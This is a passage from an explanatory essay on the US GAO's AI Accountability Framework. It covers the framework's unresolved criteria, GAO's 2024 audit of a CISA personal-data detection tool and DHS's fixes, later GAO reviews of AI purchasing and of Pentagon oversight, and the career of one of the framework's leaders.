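Among 1,000 patients, the model would make 40 mistakes in the larger group of 800 and 40 in the smaller group of 200. Its overall accuracy of 92 percent would not show the gap of 15 percentage points between the groups. Patients in the smaller group would be four times as likely to get a wrong result.

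The auditor also has to choose the right test. If "accurate" means predicting spending correctly, the model could do equally well for both groups and still overlook sick patients. The auditor needs a measure of health that does not depend on spending, such as the number of chronic illnesses, and data on patients' race. Forum participants said some organizations avoid collecting data on race because they fear liability for discrimination, which makes this check much harder.

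Practice 4.2 deals with changes over time. If the hospital system opened clinics in new areas, its mix of patients might change, which would be data drift. If better insurance let patients seek care they had previously gone without, the same illness might lead to higher spending, and the model could drift too. But a score that was unfair on its first day and stayed equally unfair would show no drift. Even excellent drift monitoring could miss that problem, so the auditor still needs the comparison between groups.

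In this case the auditor could recommend that the agency stop using spending to measure need. That would probably help, since Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

### What GAO left open

The auditor in the invented example would find the 15-point gap but could not look up whether it was too large. GAO said the framework does not specify exact criteria for evaluation or acceptable levels of performance. There was also no obvious standard to borrow. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reports that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether health models in use produce biased results.

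GAO replied that many such criteria depend on how the AI is used, which is correct but incomplete. A mistake in sorting mail does less harm than a missed case of sepsis, so a single error limit for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Forum participants similarly said that agencies may need to define and measure fairness differently depending on a program's purpose.

But the reply lets the organization under audit set many of its own standards. The agency chooses its goals and how much drift it will accept. One forum participant suggested testing a system against the organization's own definition of bias. GAO also avoided defining ethics. Ariga told AFCEA that it instead asked whether an organization had stated its ethical values and how an assessor could check its processes against them. An auditor would struggle to fault an agency with vague values or easy targets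 by its own standards.

Auditors have some protection against this, because they can question whether a target suits the risks, and the agency must still obey the law, including any law against discrimination. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether to report the same gap as a finding, so auditors need firmer criteria from regulators or specialists in the field.

The framework also lacks specific criteria for cybersecurity and privacy risks. Under practice 2.8, an auditor checks that the agency has assessed both and fixed the problems it found, but the auditor has to look elsewhere for technical standards. For federal agencies, one source is the E-Government Act, which requires privacy assessments. EPIC had wanted Congress to extend that requirement to the logic of algorithms.

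The framework also relies heavily on records, which is a problem because a careful agency can thoroughly document a bad system. Farahnaaz Khakoo-Mausel, the GAO assistant director on the project, described documentation as the key audit method for AI, because auditors cannot re-create what these systems do as they can with traditional models. The best safeguard is the set of procedures that require auditors to analyze samples of data or run the model, but many auditors lack the skills to do so. Forum participants advised audit offices to work with data scientists.

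### Who wrote it, and was it the first?

Persons's biography from the National Academy of Public Administration says he "authored the U.S. government's first AI Accountability Framework". Both "authored" and "first" need qualifying.

Ariga was the lead contact for the report. He signed the foreword with Persons and Stephen Sanford, GAO's managing director for strategic planning, and GAO listed all three as contacts. It also credited Khakoo-Mausel, two successive analysts in charge and a long list of other staff. EqualAI's podcast *In AI We Trust?* introduced Ariga and Sanford as the authors and did not mention Persons in its episode description.

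Persons was one of the two managing directors of the team that produced the framework, so "co-led" describes his role better than "authored", which suggests that he wrote it himself. He also spoke about the framework in public. At a conference that August, he said GAO's oversight of AI was still a work in progress, MeriTalk reported.

U.S. intelligence agencies published the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* on July 23, 2020, almost a year before GAO's framework. The earlier framework covers many of the same topics. Its questions include how much model drift is acceptable, who is accountable for the system, and whether an auditor could tell which version was in use at a given time. GAO cited it repeatedly and took from it a four-part list of what to disclose about a system: what it is for, what it is not for, how it was designed, and what its limits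 are.

The intelligence framework, however, is an ethics guide for the agencies' own personnel and has no procedures for an auditor. GAO added instructions on which documents to collect, what to look for in them and whom to interview. Ariga had these instructions in mind when he called GAO's report "the first of its kind" for turning aspirations into practices, procedures and questions.

That claim is reasonable for the US government but too broad worldwide. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, a notice in a magazine for government auditors, also called the framework the first of its kind. But the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had published *Auditing machine learning algorithms* in October 2020, and GAO cited that too. Britain's data protection regulator had issued a method for auditing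 AI's use of personal data three months earlier.

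## The framework in use and Persons's later work, 2022 to 2026

GAO first scored an agency against the framework in February 2024, more than a year after Persons left. Candice Wright, one of the two GAO directors in charge of the audit, told Federal News Network that it was "a first attempt" to apply the framework. The audit covered one small piece of software at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and it is the best evidence so far that the framework changed how an agency runs an AI system.

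### One system at Homeland Security

GAO set out to examine the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) use of AI for cybersecurity. DHS's 2022 public inventory listed 21 uses of AI, including two in cybersecurity, both run by the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In July 2023, after several interviews and requests for documents, CISA's staff told GAO that one of the two was not AI, but it was still in the inventory in November 2023. The DHS office that compiled the inventory had relied on each part of the department to decide what counted as AI.

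That left a tool called Automated PII Detection. PII is personally identifiable information, such as names and Social Security numbers. CISA runs a service through which companies and governments share technical details of cyber threats, which sometimes include personal information unrelated to the threat. The tool flags this information, and an analyst decides whether to remove it.

GAO chose 11 of the 31 practices. These covered all four principles and suited an early stage of AI adoption. For each practice, the auditors asked CISA the framework's questions, requested evidence and gave a grade. "Fully implemented" meant that CISA had fully or largely dealt with the questions, and "not implemented" meant that it had shown no evidence of dealing with any of them.

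| GAO's grade | Practices |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 1.5 Stakeholder involvement; 1.7 Specifications; 1.8 Compliance; 3.9 Human supervision |
| Mostly implemented | 1.1 Clear goals; 3.1 Documentation of components |
| Partially implemented | 1.2 Roles and responsibilities; 4.1 Monitoring plan |
| Minimally implemented | 3.5 Documentation of the whole system |
| Not implemented | 2.1 Sources of data; 2.2 Reliability of data |

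CISA could not tell GAO exactly which data its developers had used, because the people involved were no longer available and CISA keeps such records for only three years. Officials thought the data might have included made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. They considered the data adequate, but GAO had no way to check.

CISA also provided little documentation of testing. Of the five test reports it handed over, only two concerned this tool. One covered the analysts' review step instead of the software, and the other recorded tests that CISA ran after the current version was in use.

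CISA received the top grade for human supervision because it had considered how much supervision the tool needed and had written procedures for it. Analysts had originally checked every submission that might contain personal information. When the volume became too great, CISA changed the rules so that the tool sent them only items with more than one type of personal information. GAO published no error rate for the tool, so readers cannot tell from the grade how much personal information the tool misses.

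### What DHS fixed

GAO made eight recommendations, one about the inventory and seven about the tool. DHS accepted all eight, and GAO closed them as implemented, based on work DHS did between September 2024 and January 2025. CISA now tracks the number of detections, the false detection rate and the time the process takes, and analysts check the figures monthly. CISA also has a monitoring plan for the tool, written test procedures and a document setting out who is responsible for what.

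These are real changes, but GAO accepted rather weak answers on data. It had asked CISA to document the data used to develop the tool, and it accepted a document describing the threat information that outside partners send in and the format they use. On reliability, GAO accepted an assessment that deals largely with the tool's results, such as its false detections. CISA also said it tests the tool on a variety of name and number formats. Testing a tool's output is useful, and CISA may have had no better option with the original records gone, but such tests don't show what data the developers used.

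GAO closed the inventory recommendation because DHS had issued guidance making a manager in each part of the department responsible for accuracy. But in a report released in early 2025, the department's inspector general found that DHS had no formal process for validating the data in its AI reporting, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. He praised some steps, such as the appointment of a chief AI officer, but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

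Some of the inspector general's evidence may predate the new guidance. But DHS still had trouble with its AI inventory in July 2026, when it posted an update months late and changed whether some systems were listed as in use, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). GAO had closed its recommendation once DHS adopted a better process, without waiting to see whether the process produced an accurate list.

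### Cited more often than applied

Agencies are not required to follow the framework. In September 2025, GAO counted 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach in federal laws, executive orders and guidance. It mentioned the framework separately, as its own earlier work.

One advantage of the framework's separate status is that a new president cannot cancel it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI contained more than 100 requirements for agencies, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. GAO's recommendations based on federal AI requirements have also fared worse than those it made to DHS. GAO made 35 such recommendations to 19 agencies in December 2023, and the agencies had implemented four by July 2025. This comparison makes the framework look more effective than it is, though, because documenting one small tool is easier than getting 19 agencies to meet a changing set of rules.

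GAO also tried to get others to use the framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was preparing its own AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that came out in January 2023. Dennis Mayo, a scientist on Persons's team, wanted to make sure NIST knew about GAO's work and sent a link in the email *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework* (2021). The email is evidence that GAO promoted the framework, but it does not establish that NIST borrowed anything from it.

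Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist, presented the framework to a Senate committee in May 2023 and said GAO looked forward to seeing agencies use it. He also described obstacles, saying that agencies often had limited access to information about systems they bought from companies and that they lacked technical staff. An official at a GAO roundtable had reported more than 2,000 open positions requiring digital skills at one agency.

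In *Veterans Affairs* (2025), Carol Harris, a GAO director for information technology, recommended the framework to the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose reported AI uses had grown from 40 to 229 in a year. Harris summarized the framework's practices for a House subcommittee but did not score any of the department's systems against them.

In March 2022, GAO recommended that the Department of Defense consider the framework's governance practices in future AI strategies. GAO closed the recommendation after the department's 2023 strategy included the framework's four principles of governance, data, performance and monitoring. Almost any competent AI strategy would cover those subjects, so their inclusion is little evidence that anyone at the department used the framework's questions on an actual system.

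GAO is a more convincing adopter. In its *AI Strategy* (2026), it lists the framework among the key policies for its own use of AI and promises to meet the standards it applies to other agencies. It was also fairly candid about its progress, rating its work on data and infrastructure "foundational", the lowest of three levels. It had yet to create a framework for recording where its data comes from, and CISA had failed on a similar point two years earlier.

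### What GAO found in 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, published in April 2026, reviewed 13 AI purchases involving 44 contracts and agreements. The buyers were the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases.

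GAO assessed the agencies against guidance from the White House budget office, which expects agencies to share what they learn through an online repository that GSA develops. Officials at all four agencies, including GSA, said they were not prepared to do this because their policies did not require them to collect those lessons.

In its 2021 framework, GAO gave agencies the practical advice to secure access to a vendor's data and models in the contract. That advice is less useful because an agency that negotiates good terms has no routine way of passing them on, so the next agency may have to work out its own. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

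In October, GAO reported on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's own approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. It surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services and some intelligence agencies, about one AI use each. GAO asked how well these uses followed the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, rather than the 31 practices. The tenets and practices overlap in areas such as risk and monitoring.

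According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four of the ten respondents said that none of the requirements for their system matched the tenets. Four had not identified operational risks. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other three did not know, which means they had missed one of the most basic points in the framework. Nine had at least begun to set up an oversight body. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, so these ten cases cannot show how common the problems are.

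The office meant to help these teams had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. The council that coordinates Responsible AI work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four Pentagon organizations said it could have helped with problems they had during that period.

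The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem. However, it had agreed in 2022 to define who does what when its organizations work together on AI, and it now expects to finish in April 2027. GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out the earlier recommendations.

### Generative models and agents

GAO wrote the framework when most government AI sorted, scored or predicted things. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, has since spread through federal agencies. GAO acknowledges that federal oversight "needs to evolve" as a result, but in 2025 Harris presented the same 31 practices GAO had published four years earlier.

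Most of the framework's governance practices apply well to chatbots. An agency that buys one still needs a clear purpose for it, someone in charge of it and a plan for what could go wrong.

The data practices fit commercial models worst. CISA lost the records of its own development data, but an agency that buys a commercial model never had such records. Developers often train these models on text and images from the internet, and vendors may not disclose what they used. An Air Force respondent to the Pentagon survey complained that vendors' models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). If an auditor applied practice 2.1 strictly, many commercial models would fail it. That finding would be accurate, but it would not help the agency tell a safe use from a dangerous one.

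In its own strategy, GAO puts more weight on checking the output. Before staff use AI-generated content in audit work, a person must review it, it must rest on verifiable sources, and staff must disclose that they used AI. A reviewer can compare a summary with the original documents without knowing how the model was trained. This approach suits an agency that writes reports, but it would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that answers thousands of people a day, because the agency could realistically check only a sample of the answers.

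GAO's definition of model drift was a little loose for a fixed model, but it fits a commercial model that the vendor keeps updating, because the same request may get a different answer next month. An agency using such a model needs to know which version it has and to repeat its tests after each update, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of changes.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, are harder to oversee. If an agent looks up a person's records, fills in a form and sends a letter, an official who approves only the letter may not notice that the agent opened the wrong records. Approving every step would catch more mistakes but use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. An auditor would want strict limits on what the agent can open and a log of everything it did. The framework's traceability practice calls for less than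 a full log: agencies document the results of their monitoring and any corrections. GAO will face the same problem because it is developing agents for its own staff.

Another old objection to auditing by checklist is that organizations learn to produce the right documents without improving what they do. The DHS audit partly supports this objection, since CISA satisfied most of the recommendations by writing something down. But by asking for documents, GAO also found that DHS had listed a system as AI when its own operators did not consider it AI, and that CISA could not show it had tested the tool before using it. Running the software would not have revealed either problem. A good audit needs both document review and testing, and the framework allows for both, since practice 3.3 lets auditors run test cases themselves. The 11 practices GAO chose for DHS did not include that one or the ones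 on bias and drift.

### Persons at PwC and Beowulf

Persons joined the accounting and consulting firm PwC in 2023 as a principal. An older profile from the National Academy of Public Administration lists him in PwC's Digital Assurance and Transparency division, and his biography at the publisher O'Reilly says he worked with boards and executives on digital assurance. AI assurance, the closest commercial equivalent of a GAO audit, is an independent, evidence-based opinion on whether a system or the controls around it meet stated criteria.

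But he did other work at PwC. The Space Symposium, a space industry conference, introduced him as a "Digital Engineering Leader" whose team handled the strategy, design, delivery and governance of AI and other new technology. A firm can both design AI systems and assess them, but it cannot credibly give an independent opinion on a system it designed.

The National Academy of Public Administration says in its current profile of Persons that he built an AI business of "eight-figure scale" at PwC, meaning at least $10 million. It also credits him with guidance for audit committees (the directors who oversee a company's auditors) and with co-writing PwC's main publications on AI governance, which it says financial regulators now cite. It does not name the publications, so their influence is hard to check.

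Persons left PwC in 2026 and founded a firm that advises boards, chief executives and government leaders. The profile calls it Beowulf Technologies in one place and Beowulf Strategy, LLC in another. The "more than $22 billion in enterprise value" cited in the profile is the value of the organizations whose leaders he advises, not of his firm. He also runs retreats where boards move money out of low-value AI experiments and set up governance for the rest.

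The profile describes AI as "too strategic for IT alone" and "too regulated to scale without trust". On this view, the board itself should make decisions about AI, as it would about any large investment, and governance helps make growth possible. The Pentagon similarly expects Responsible AI to speed up adoption by giving people confidence in the systems. Under the framework, leaders should also set goals and take responsibility for the results. Persons worked for Congress when he was at GAO, but as an adviser he works for the organizations that use the AI.

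### Public auditors and paid assurers

The agencies GAO audits do not choose it or pay for the audit. GAO started the DHS review on the Comptroller General's authority, without a request. A company, by contrast, picks and pays its assurer and can hire another the next year. Professional standards require the assurer to stay objective, but it still has a financial reason to keep the client happy. GAO's weakness is that it depends on Congress for money. When its funding lapsed in the fall of 2025, it shut down, and most of its staff were not allowed to work.

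GAO also has a legal right to agencies' records, but that right is less useful when agencies resist. In *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on GAO's review of how the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used data at six agencies. GAO could not determine the full extent of the team's access or whether it followed security rules. Two of the agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

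A paid assurer has no such legal right and sees only what the contract allows. In practice it may see more than GAO does, because a client who wants a favorable opinion has a reason to cooperate. If the client built the model, the assurer may be able to examine training data that a federal agency using the model has never seen. But the client also helps decide what the assurer examines, and may leave out the system that most needs attention. The assurer can refuse the job or state the limits of its opinion, but it cannot compel the client to give it access.

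The difference is greatest in what the public learns. GAO normally publishes its findings with the agency's response, and later reports whether the agency did what it promised. One exception is the 2022 Pentagon audit, from which GAO removed information the department considered sensitive. A private assurance report usually goes to the client, who decides who else may read it. If CISA had hired a firm to examine its tool, CISA's managers could have learned that the data records were missing, but probably nobody else would have.
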